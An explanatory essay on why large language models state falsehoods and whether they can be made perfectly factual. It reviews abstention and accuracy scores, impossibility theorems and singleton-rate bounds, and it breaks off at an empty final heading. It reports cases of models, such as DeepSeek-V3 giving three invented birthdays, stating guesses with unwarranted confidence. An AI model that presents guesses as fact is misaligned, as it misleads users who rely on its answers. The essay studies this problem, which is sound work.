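# Whether Large Language Models Can Be Made Perfectly Factual, and What Follows If They Cannot

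## What it would mean for a language model to be always right

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. These programs run ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the other chatbots that many people now use to look things up. They get a lot right, but they also state falsehoods, often in the same fluent and confident tone. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can eliminate these errors.

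In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and the first author of their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Everyone can agree that this is bad, but it is harder to say what would count as solving the problem. The model could name the right day, decline to answer, or offer a date and admit that it is a guess. Much of the dispute over whether models can be made perfectly factual comes from people assuming different standards for success.

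### How a model comes by an answer

Developers build a model in two stages. During pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters (billions of internal numbers) so that the token that actually comes next, a word or fragment of a word, gets a higher probability. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the Kalai paper, points out that nothing in the text marks which statements are true. This stage produces the base model, which continues a text plausibly. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it will tend to supply a date, whether or not that date appeared in its training text.

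Post-training then turns this autocomplete into an assistant. In a common version, people or other models rate sample replies, and the developers adjust the parameters to make highly rated replies more likely. Developers often do this partly to reduce falsehoods. During post-training they can also train a model to reply "I don't know", or train it out of doing so.

The finished model can answer from its parameters alone or with the help of tools such as search. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call these parametric and tool-augmented. Answering parametrically is something like recall, because whatever the model needs must already be in its parameters. With a search tool, software fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input, and the model composes its answer from them. Search helps with facts that somebody has published,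 but it also adds new sources of error, such as a bad page. Unless stated otherwise, what follows is about recall, because the argument over stored knowledge is clearest there.

### Errors, hallucinations and blanks

A factual error is a false statement about the world, however the speaker words it. "Hallucination" has a broad and a narrow sense. Broadly, it means any plausible falsehood a model generates. Kalai used the term this way in a lecture at MIT in March 2026. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on the lecture, defines a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs. In the narrow sense, which Yona and colleagues argue for, a falsehood is a hallucination only if the model states it without qualification. By their definition, a wrong answer such as "I'm not certain, but possibly 15 June" is a factual error but not a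 hallucination.

Even careful authors switch between the narrow and broad senses of "hallucination". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) begins with the narrow sense, "confident, plausible falsehoods", but later uses the broad one, counting every incorrect response towards the hallucination rate. Switching from the broad sense to the narrow one lowers the number of hallucinations without making any statement more accurate.

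The remaining terms are easier to understand with numbers. OpenAI's summary gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Each percentage is equivalent to a count out of 100 questions. The last row shows an imaginary model that answers "I don't know" to everything.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
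| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 48% | 22% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 99% | 24% | 24% |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | undefined |

Abstention means declining to answer, and coverage is the share of questions that a model attempts. Accuracy is the share of all questions that it answers correctly, so an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer. Attempted accuracy is the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but GPT-5-thinking-mini has almost twice the attempted accuracy, because o4-mini's two extra right answers came with 49 extra wrong ones. When Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison for *Nature*, the figures changed (16.0% right and 20.8% wrong for the GPT-5 model, 20.6% and 76.8% for o4-mini), but o4-mini still led on accuracy and the GPT-5 model on attempted accuracy.

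Bigger models show the same difference between the two measures. The *Nature* paper also has SimpleQA scores from February 2026 for four models then at or near the frontier. The scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 71% of the questions correctly and 28% wrongly. GPT-5 got 49% right and 44% wrong, Grok 4 got 49% right and 47% wrong, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right and 30% wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy of the four, but it left about a third of the questions blank, and its attempted accuracy of roughly 55% was slightly above GPT-5's 53%.

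"Error rate" also needs a definition. GPT-5-thinking-mini's 26 wrong answers are 26% of all the questions and 54% of the ones it attempted. A promise to keep errors under 5% means little unless it specifies whether that is 5% of all questions or of attempted ones.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, and a calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and states 0% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, while a model that is always right and states 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration score. Yona and colleagues describe a model that states 60%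 confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help separate right answers from wrong ones, an ability researchers call discrimination.

### Four things "always right" could mean

Someone who wants a model to be always right might be asking for any of these:

1. It answers every question, and every answer is correct.
2. It is never wrong when it answers, though it may decline.
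3. Its errors stay below a rate that somebody has chosen.
4. It never sounds surer than it is.

Answering everything correctly is the most demanding standard, and no system can meet it, for reasons given below. Never being wrong when answering is trivial. The model in the last row of the table manages it, as does a more useful program that Kalai and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper. That program combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, so it can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it otherwise replies "I don't know". Such programs show that zero errors is possible at some level of coverage, but not whether it is possible at a level anyone would want. Yona and colleagues call a model that refuses whenever it isn't certain "practically useless".

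A limit on errors is closer to what people ask of a reference book or a colleague, and the right limit depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues compare making up what an acronym stands for with making up an elevator's capacity limit. But a model that never answers also meets any limit on errors, and it never sounds surer than it is. A model that puts "I may be wrong" before every sentence also avoids sounding too sure, but it gives users no way to tell which sentences to check.

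So any target other than answering everything correctly has to specify both coverage and errors, and the question is how much coverage a model can keep as its errors fall. For GPT-5-thinking-mini in the table, the ideal change would be to withhold the 26 wrong answers and keep the 22 right ones, which is harder than withholding all 48.

### Why no system answers everything correctly

Some questions have no available answer. If nobody ever published a private person's birthday, neither a larger model nor a search engine will find it. OpenAI concludes that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever the model's size or its ability to search and reason. It doesn't estimate how many real questions are like this, but a single one is enough to keep accuracy below 100%. Other questions have an answer that nobody can compute in practice, such as the content of a well-encrypted message. Others are ambiguous.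 In one example from the 2025 paper, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a reply about mobiles.

Some questions rest on a false premise. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) gives the example of a request for reasons why drinking water causes cancer. A model can correctly respond that water doesn't cause cancer, but any list of reasons, which is what the user asked for, would be false. In tests for *FreshLLMs* (2023), T5 and PaLM, two early families of Google models, handled between 0.0% and 1.6% of false-premise questions correctly, and larger versions did no better. OpenAI's models did better, which the paper attributed to training for such questions, so the problem looks more like something developers can change than a fixed limit.

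The world also changes after training ends. FreshQA, the question set used in *FreshLLMs*, has 600 questions, which fall into four groups according to *HalluLens* (2025): those whose answers never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within a year or less, and those with false premises. Its makers have to keep revising the answer key. A model's parameters don't change after training, so the models of 2023 gave outdated answers to the fast-changing questions. Search fixes much of this. Many test designers instead avoid questions whose answers change. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, limits its test of stored knowledge to facts that are static or that the question ties to a date, such as who was US president in 1995. That is sensible for a test, but the scores don't show how well a model answers users' questions about changing facts.

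Contested questions are a worse problem, because waiting doesn't settle them. Historians can still disagree about who invented the radio, and the best reply describes the disagreement. A grader whose answer key lists one name may well mark that reply wrong. Yona and colleagues leave contested claims out of their analysis, and their argument is strongest for factual questions with a clear answer.

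Finally, the answer key itself can be wrong. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found noisy and incorrect labels in OpenAI's SimpleQA and built a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, which required reconciling conflicting sources. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) argues more generally that many benchmarks are used to draw conclusions about truth even though they label answers by agreement with a supplied reference. It acknowledges that its own human labels also contain errors. If 3 of 100 reference answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97, and a model would have to match the 3 wrong answers to score 100.

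These limits apply equally to an encyclopaedia or a well-read person, and none of them forces anyone to say something false. One can decline to give the unlisted birthday, correct the false premise, say when the changing fact was true, and report the dispute. The limits rule out answering every question correctly, but they do not rule out the other three targets.

### Honesty and correctness

The target of sounding no more certain than it is differs from a model's other targets because it compares the model's words with its own confidence rather than with the facts. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if what it states is (almost) always true, and undeluded if what it believes is (almost) always true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a similar distinction, scoring honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by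 comparing that belief with the known answer.

Honesty and correctness can each occur without the other. A person who learned a wrong date at school and repeats it in good faith is honest but mistaken. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Kalai's real birthday on a fourth attempt, the answer would have been correct by luck, but stating it without qualification would still have misrepresented a program whose answer changed every time.

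*Truthful AI* called it unclear whether GPT-3, a 2020 model, had beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* cites mounting evidence that newer models do in a meaningful sense, and it counts an answer as a belief only if the model gives it consistently. Yona and colleagues don't need a model to have beliefs. They use its intrinsic uncertainty, meaning how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again, which can be estimated by repeating the question. Their proposed goal, faithful uncertainty, is for the confidence a model expresses to match its intrinsic uncertainty. Unlike calibration, this doesn't depend on how often the answers are true, so a model that confidently gives the same wrong date a hundred times in a row would still meet the goal.

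### Inevitable or not

Readers drew opposite conclusions from the Kalai paper when it appeared in September 2025. OpenAI's summary calls it a common misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, and says they are not, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield wrote, in an article republished by ScienceAlert, that the paper shows them to be "mathematically inevitable". Computerworld's headline said OpenAI had admitted this. Illinois Tech's library guide, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, cites that headline and states that inevitability is now known. The Decoder titled its article *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*. Some coverage, such as Digital Watch's *OpenAI study links AI hallucinations to flawed testing incentives*, led instead with the paper's criticism of scoring.

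OpenAI describes the paper's claims more accurately. One passage has the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", and the theorem behind the headlines is about models fresh from pretraining. But showing that a model can avoid errors by abstaining establishes very little, since a model that always replies "I don't know" avoids them too. Xing's more interesting objection is practical. He expects that users would leave if ChatGPT declined even 30% of queries. This is a guess, which he supports with the finding that people engaged less with an air-quality display in Salt Lake City when it flagged uncertain readings. Yona and colleagues have better support for a related concern, that a model which abstains enough to be safe withholds too many correct answers. They therefore consider honest hedging a better aim. Kalai and colleagues think that better scoring would lead developers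 to build models that abstain when they should. Who is right depends largely on how well a model can identify its own wrong answers before it gives them.

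## What the impossibility theorems prove

Before the Kalai paper appeared, other researchers had published proofs with "inevitable" or "always" in their titles. Some researchers use the theory of what computers can calculate to argue that no model gets every answer right. Others study learning from examples and show that a program that never says anything false must sometimes leave true things unsaid. All of them use "hallucination" in the broad sense. The implications for ChatGPT depend on the assumptions, especially whether the model may decline to answer.

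### A truth built to defeat every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a model only as a computer program that takes in text and outputs text. A ground truth function, f, represents the facts by giving the only correct output for each possible input. The model is trained on inputs paired with their correct outputs, as many as the developer likes. It hallucinates if, at every stage of training, there is at least one input on which its output differs from that of f. The question is whether any model can learn every possible f if it sees enough examples.

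The proof that none can uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues list the models, counting each one separately after no training examples, after one, after two and so on. They also number all the possible inputs. They then imagine a table of what every model on the list outputs for every input. Here is the corner of such a table, with made-up answers:

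| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | **3** |
| Truth, first version | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Truth, second version | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The first version of the truth comes from going down the diagonal and changing each answer, here by adding one. Model 1 is then wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and model n on question n, so every model errs at least once, however far the list goes.

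The second version of the proof guarantees more than one error per model. The correct answer to question n must now differ from the answers of all the first n models, which is always possible because there are infinitely many strings to choose from. Model 1 is therefore wrong on every question, model 2 is wrong from question 2 onwards, and every model on the list makes infinitely many errors.

This argument works for any list of models that a computer could print out. One such list includes every current language model, because they all run in polynomial time (their computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). Xu and colleagues extend the result to any computable model by treating the model and its stages of training as a list.

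The truth in the bottom rows depends on what the models answer, unlike ordinary facts such as a person's birthday. In effect, the developer has to choose a model first, and the mathematician then picks facts that contradict its answers. So the theorem shows that no model can learn the truth in every conceivable world, but it does not show that a given model must fail in ours. Xu and colleagues argue that the result still applies because their formal world is part of the real one, but that only helps if people ask questions whose answers behave like f.

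Some real problems are provably beyond what a model can compute. A polynomial-time model can't write out every string of length n over a two-letter alphabet, because there are 2ⁿ of them, over a billion when n is 30. No program at all can correctly decide, for every pair of statements in first-order logic (the standard formal language of mathematics), whether one follows from the other. But these problems don't explain why a model gets a date of birth wrong.

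Bowen Xu (2025) further objects, in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a big enough table could in theory hold every right answer. He also points out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that "I don't know" is not a wrong answer even though it differs from the correct one.

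The last objection matters most here. Under the formal definition, "I don't know" is another string that doesn't match f, so a model that always abstains hallucinates on every question it could have answered. Xu and colleagues relax this when they discuss the practical implications, accepting that a model which never answers never hallucinates and that a model may refuse any number of questions. But they say that once it answers a question from outside its training data, it will hallucinate "in some formal world". This is true but very weak, since someone who works out 14159 + 26535 without having seen the sum before would also be wrong in some conceivable world.

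Xu and colleagues also say that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to a model that draws on a database or search engine, because such a model gets information about f from outside its training examples.

### The halting problem

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) go further in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, arguing that no improvement in architecture, data or fact-checking can eliminate hallucinations, because every stage from collecting data to generating text has a non-zero probability of producing them. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument in two steps: a model can't verify all its responses because its training data are incomplete, and it can't detect all its own hallucinations because a program that did so could also solve the halting problem.

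The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose there were such a program, called a decider. Then somebody could write a contrary program that reads another program's text, uses the decider to check whether that program stops when run on its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that this is essentially the diagonal argument again.

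*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents such questions as a dilemma, in which a model that refuses is incomplete and a model that answers inevitably hallucinates. The claim about answering is too strong, because a model can answer many halting questions correctly. Turing's proof shows only that no program answers all of them correctly. Incompleteness is no objection to a model that may abstain. A checker that runs a program for one minute, reports that it stops if it does, and otherwise replies "I don't know" is incomplete but never wrong. Suzuki and colleagues make a similar point about the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sets, where the correct reply is that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove it.

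The halting argument rules out a perfect judge of every possible claim, but not a checker that sometimes declines to give a verdict. It also sets no minimum for the non-zero probability of error, which could be one in a trillion.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never come up

Suzuki and colleagues accept that errors on infinitely many inputs are unavoidable, but they deny that this matters in practice. They prove a stronger version of the result, in which there is a single ground truth on which every computable model makes infinitely many errors, even when each input has a set of acceptable outputs. No computer could calculate that ground truth, because a program that did would itself be one of the models and would make no errors.

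Suppose half of all queries are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on forever. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the rest wrongly makes infinitely many errors, but users see an error only about once in a million queries. Suzuki and colleagues therefore measure the probability that the model gives an unacceptable answer to a question drawn from those that users ask. They prove that a suitable training method can bring this probability arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the correct answers are. They compare this to information theory, where engineers routinely ignore errors of vanishing probability, though they concede that whether this is acceptable depends on the application.

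The proof uses a simple program, Rote Memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer. It returns the stored answer when a user asks a stored question and an empty string otherwise. Because very long questions are rare enough to ignore and there are only finitely many shorter ones, a large enough training set will contain nearly all the questions that users are likely to ask.

The theorem has these conditions:

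- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the users' questions.
- Every training answer is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues say that the argument essentially still works if the most common answer to each question is acceptable.
- There is enough data. To know in advance how much is enough, the developer also needs a limit on how often long questions occur.

Real training data do not meet these conditions. Web text is not a random sample of what users will ask, and it repeats some misconceptions more often than it corrects them. The world also changes between training and use.

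The biggest problem is the amount of data needed, because it grows exponentially with the length of the question. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and "who invented radio" has 18. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about how language works, every training method needs an exponential amount of data in the worst case. But real text states many facts only once, and Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used such facts to derive a lower bound on some models' errors.

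Suzuki and colleagues don't offer Rote Memorizer as a way to build a chatbot, and they say its huge data requirement doesn't mean real models need that much. They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, and the diagonal argument doesn't explain it. This seems right, but a developer can learn very little from it about how to reduce the errors.

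If the program in their theorem, Rote Memorizer, may answer "I don't know" instead of returning the empty string, it never gives a wrong answer, provided that its training answers are all acceptable. This holds even if it has seen only ten examples. More data would let it answer more questions, but it would still make no errors. This version is much like the program that Kalai and colleagues built from a calculator and a database, and it has the same drawback.

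Bowen Xu points out that someone who tells a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x doesn't want to hear "I don't know" when they ask for 1 × 2. A useful system has to generalise beyond its records, and nothing guarantees that what it learned from past cases will hold in new ones. He concludes that some false generalisation is inevitable in an open world, where new tasks and future events need not resemble the training data. This is a better argument for inevitability than the diagonal argument, because it concerns what people want from a model. But as he says, it applies to people too, and it doesn't imply any particular error rate.

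### Saying something true

The other family of theorems does not involve questions. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between a generator and an adversary, in which a "language" is a set of strings. Both players know a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite as long as the languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that each eventually appears. After each string, the generator must produce a new one, and it is never told whether its string was in the language. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the secret language.

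This applies to facts if each string is a statement and each language is the set of statements true in one possible world. The adversary shows the generator true statements, and the generator has to produce new true ones.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that every such list has a generator that succeeds. The result surprised people in the field because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that identifying the secret language from examples is impossible for most lists. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) notes that identification is impossible even for the simple languages that finite automata, very basic computing machines, can produce.

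Generating is easier because the generator can give correct answers without knowing which language is the secret one. Suppose the list contains only the even numbers and the multiples of four, and the adversary has shown 8, 20 and 4. The generator can safely say 12, which belongs to both languages, but 6 could be wrong because it isn't a multiple of four. A generator that says only multiples of four will never be wrong, even if the secret language is the even numbers.

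*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains how the general algorithm extends this idea. In each round, the generator keeps candidate languages that contain every string shown so far and arranges them in a chain, each inside the one before. It then picks a new string from the smallest language it has reached in the chain. After enough rounds, the secret language is permanently in the chain. From then on, the generator picks from either the secret language or one inside it, so all its strings are valid.

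If the list is finite, a different algorithm succeeds after a number of distinct examples that depends only on the list, according to *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). For infinite lists, the theorem guarantees that the errors will eventually stop but sets no limit on how long this takes. It also allows the generator to choose its own topic, whereas a chatbot's user chooses the topic and is not helped by a true statement about something else.

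### Saying everything true

The cautious generator in the example never outputs 2, 6 or 10, although all three may be valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm narrows its output in this way, and asked whether the narrowing is unavoidable. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas answered in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that it is unavoidable for most lists.

They replaced the adversary with random samples from the secret language and asked whether a generator could have two properties. A generator is consistent if the probability that it can output anything invalid goes to zero as its training data grow. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every valid string it hasn't seen goes to one. For most lists, no generator in a large class that includes next-token predictors can have both.

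A list containing only the even numbers and the multiples of four isn't enough to prove this. The generator can produce multiples of four until it sees a number such as 6, then switch to all the even numbers. If the secret language is the even numbers, such a number will eventually appear, so the generator achieves both consistency and breadth. The theorem requires a list whose languages can't be identified from examples.

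In one example, language 1,000 contains every whole number from 1 to 1,000 and all the powers of two. Language 1,001 contains every whole number from 1 to 1,001 and all the powers of two, and so on for each number. The list also includes the language of all positive whole numbers. Suppose the adversary has shown 1 to 1,000 and some larger powers of two. If the secret language is language 1,000, then 1,001 is invalid, and a consistent generator must eventually rule it out. But if the secret language is all the positive whole numbers, a generator that rules out 1,001 loses breadth. The adversary can wait until the generator has ruled out 1,001 and then reveal it. The same problem then arises with 1,002, and so on forever.

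In general, the possible outputs of a generator with both properties would eventually be exactly the valid strings it hadn't seen, so anyone able to check which strings it could produce could identify the secret language on the list. Angluin's work implies that identifying the language is impossible for most lists.

Breadth in this sense is far more than anyone asks of a chatbot, since a generator lacks it if there is even one true statement it can't produce. Without full breadth, a generator can eventually stop making errors and still produce half of the secret language, as shown in later work that *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) builds on. No generator can guarantee more than half in this game, because the adversary can get to the other half first.

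The generator cannot abstain, but in a chatbot, the true things that a cautious generator leaves unsaid would become questions it declines to answer. So the theorem gives some formal support to the idea that avoiding errors reduces coverage. It doesn't measure how much coverage a real model loses, which Yona and colleagues try to do.

### When a few errors buy a lot of breadth

Ganju and colleagues add deadlines to the game. They rank the strings, with simpler or more plausible ones first, and count a string only if the generator produces it by its deadline. They prove that, for some lists, however generous the deadlines, every generator that eventually stops making errors reaches points where the share of strings it has produced on time is arbitrarily close to zero.

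The list with the powers of two shows why. Suppose the secret language contains all the whole numbers, but the adversary shows only strings from language 1,000 for a very long time. A generator that avoids errors has to keep to that language too. Only 1,020 of the first billion whole numbers belong to it, so the deadlines for almost all the others can pass before the adversary shows anything outside it.

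Ganju and colleagues show that a generator can produce half of the language on time, again the most possible, if it is allowed to guess occasionally and make errors at a rate that falls towards zero. The deadlines must grow faster than in proportion to a string's rank, because no error rate that falls to zero is enough when they are merely proportional. If the string ranked i is due by turn i², for example, the number of errors has to grow roughly as fast as the square root of the number of turns, which would mean something like 1,000 errors in the first million turns.

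Of these theorems, this one comes closest to showing that a generator should make some errors. But it concerns the worst possible lists, and nobody has shown that the facts of our world form such a list. It also assumes that the generator must produce something on every turn. Still, it gives us reason to expect that going from very few errors to none could be much harder than getting to very few.

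### Detecting falsehoods automatically

A model could avoid many of these trade-offs if something reliably flagged its false statements. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues study when this is possible in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). Their detector sees the true statements one at a time, as the generator did, and can check whether the model would output any given string. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model ever outputs anything false.

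"(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models" proves that a hallucination detector exists for a list of languages exactly when the secret language can be identified from examples. If it can be identified, a detector can do so and then compare the model's outputs with it. To prove the converse, the paper treats each language on the list as if it were a model and runs the detector on it. Any language that lacks a string already shown is ruled out. The detector eventually rules out any language that contains the secret one plus extra strings, so the first language on the list to survive both tests is eventually the secret one.

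Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a list containing the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and mistakenly claim that no detector exists for it. The smallest multiple of any number is the number itself, so a learner can identify the language by always guessing the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. No detector exists, however, for the list with the powers of two.

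Detection becomes possible when the detector also sees labelled falsehoods. A detector that sees only 4, 8, 12 and so on never gets direct evidence that 6 is false, but one label marking it false settles the matter. If the detector eventually sees every possible statement labelled true or false, it can wait for a false statement that the model would output. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable list. Kalavasis and colleagues similarly found that negative examples make it possible to have both consistency and breadth. Both groups take this as support for training models on human feedback. That is reasonable, since labels carry information that true text alone doesn't, but the proof by Karbasi and colleagues relies on every false statement eventually getting a label. They leave open how many labels a detector needs, and whether detection still works if some are wrong.

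Bowen Xu doubts that training a detector solves the problem, because the detector also has to generalise to new cases and will get some of them wrong. But an imperfect detector can still be useful. The theorem by Karbasi and colleagues is about a final verdict on everything the model could ever say, and it doesn't settle how good a fallible signal about a single answer can be.

None of these theorems sets a minimum error rate for a chatbot that may decline to answer:

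| Work | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Bearing on a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Each input has one correct output; the model learns only from examples; "I don't know" counts as wrong | For every model, there is a truth on which it makes infinitely many errors | No model can solve every computable problem; the theorem gives no error rate and doesn't cover models with search |
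| Banerjee and colleagues | The model must judge every possible claim | No model can detect all its own hallucinations | Perfect self-checking is impossible, but a checker can decline to give a verdict |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Training questions match users' questions; training answers are acceptable; data are vast | Errors on infinitely many inputs can have a probability close to zero | The diagonal argument doesn't explain everyday errors, but real data don't meet the conditions |
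| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | The list of languages is countable; every valid string eventually appears; the generator chooses what to say | Some generator eventually stops making errors | A program can produce new statements without errors, though not necessarily the ones a user wants |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Nobody can identify the language from valid examples; breadth means being able to say every valid thing | Consistency and breadth conflict | Avoiding all errors can cost coverage, by an amount the theorem doesn't measure |
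| Ganju and colleagues | The list is the worst possible; the generator must speak on every turn; strings have deadlines | Generators that stop making errors lose almost all timely breadth; a falling error rate can restore it | Eliminating the last few errors may be very costly |
| Karbasi and colleagues | The detector sees only true statements, or sees every statement with a correct label | Without labels, detection requires an identifiable language; with labels, it is always possible | Labelled falsehoods help; an imperfect detector remains possible without them |

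## Why rare facts produce errors, and how much a model can store

Suzuki and colleagues proved that a program which memorises its training data can make errors negligible if the data cover nearly everything people ask. Real text doesn't cover that much, partly because it states so many facts only once. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) used these one-off facts to estimate how often a model can be expected to make things up just after pretraining. A model can also get facts wrong that appeared many times in its training text, and how much its parameters can store affects these errors.

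### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary if someone who hasn't read about it can't work it out. Their example is a post reporting that someone called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 isn't arbitrary, because anyone who knows how numbers work can check it.

To predict text well, a model has to assign some probability to facts that aren't in its training data, such as what a particular person ate for lunch. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates this probability by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in the data by the number of examples. The result is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate.

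Suppose 100 posts each state somebody's birthday. Eight celebrities appear ten times each, and 20 other people appear once. The singleton rate is 20 out of 100, so there is about a 20% chance that the next post will give a birthday that isn't in the data yet. To see why, take away any one post and check whether the other 99 contain the same birthday. They do for the 80 celebrity posts and don't for the other 20, so 20% of the posts would have been news if they had arrived last. (The singleton rate is a share of posts. As a share of people, the singletons are 20 out of 28, or 71%.)

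A model that predicts these posts well therefore gives about 20% of its probability to birthdays absent from its training data. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. When the model generates posts, about 20% of them will state one of these birthdays, and nearly all of those will be false. This is harmless in a phone keyboard, which only has to suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", but it is bad in a program people use to look things up.

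Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and "hallucination" has its broad sense. The third term is tiny when plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The proof assumes that each document states at most one arbitrary fact, that all the training documents are true, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Real text is messier, which should mostly increase hallucination. People are somewhat predictable, though, so if Alexa Wilkins had the same lunch every day, a model could learn the pattern and guess correctly.

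### From generating answers to judging them

The 2024 result is about a model that writes without being asked anything. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues extend it to questions and allow "I don't know" as a valid response. They do this by comparing generation with a second task called "Is It Valid?".

In this task, a judge sees a response and has to label it valid or an error. Half of the test examples come from the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half are wrong responses picked uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the judge: it labels a response valid if its own probability of generating that response is greater than 1 divided by the number of possible wrong responses. The theorem for the simplest case is:

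error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid responses ÷ wrong responses) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. The birthday example shows where the factor of 2 comes from. The 364 wrong dates together make up half of the test, so each one is 1/728 of it. The model labels a wrong date valid only if it generates that date with a probability above 1/364, which is twice 1/728. So each wrong date it labels valid adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

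The judge also labels a valid response an error when the model gives that response a low probability. If such responses are common in the training text, low-probability responses must be about as common in a calibrated model's output. There are few valid responses and each of these has a low probability, so they can make up only a little of that output, and the rest is errors.

Suppose a person's birthday isn't in the training text, and a model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It mislabels only the true date, and its misclassification rate is 50%. Doubling this and subtracting 1/364 gives an error rate of at least 99.7%. The actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

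### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

The bound is useful only if δ is small. Responses above the threshold make up some share of the training text and some share of the model's output, and δ is the difference between those two shares. If they are 70% of the text but 60% of the output, δ is 10 percentage points.

Pretraining tends to remove such gaps. It minimises cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the text that comes next. In the example, the developer could lower the loss by multiplying all the above-threshold probabilities by slightly more than one and rescaling so the total stays at 100%. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier equals δ in size. If δ isn't zero, the loss isn't at a minimum, and more training should reduce it. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment,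 which seems likely for a large neural network.

"Calibration" here refers to how often the model generates different responses, not to the confidence a chatbot expresses in words. It is a weak requirement, since a model that generates every possible response equally often has a δ of zero.

The bound is uninformative when δ is large. Suppose a model always gives the wrong date, 3 July, for the missing birthday. It puts all its probability on a date that never appears in the training text as this person's birthday, so δ is 100% and the bound drops to zero, although the model is always wrong.

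### The birthday calculation

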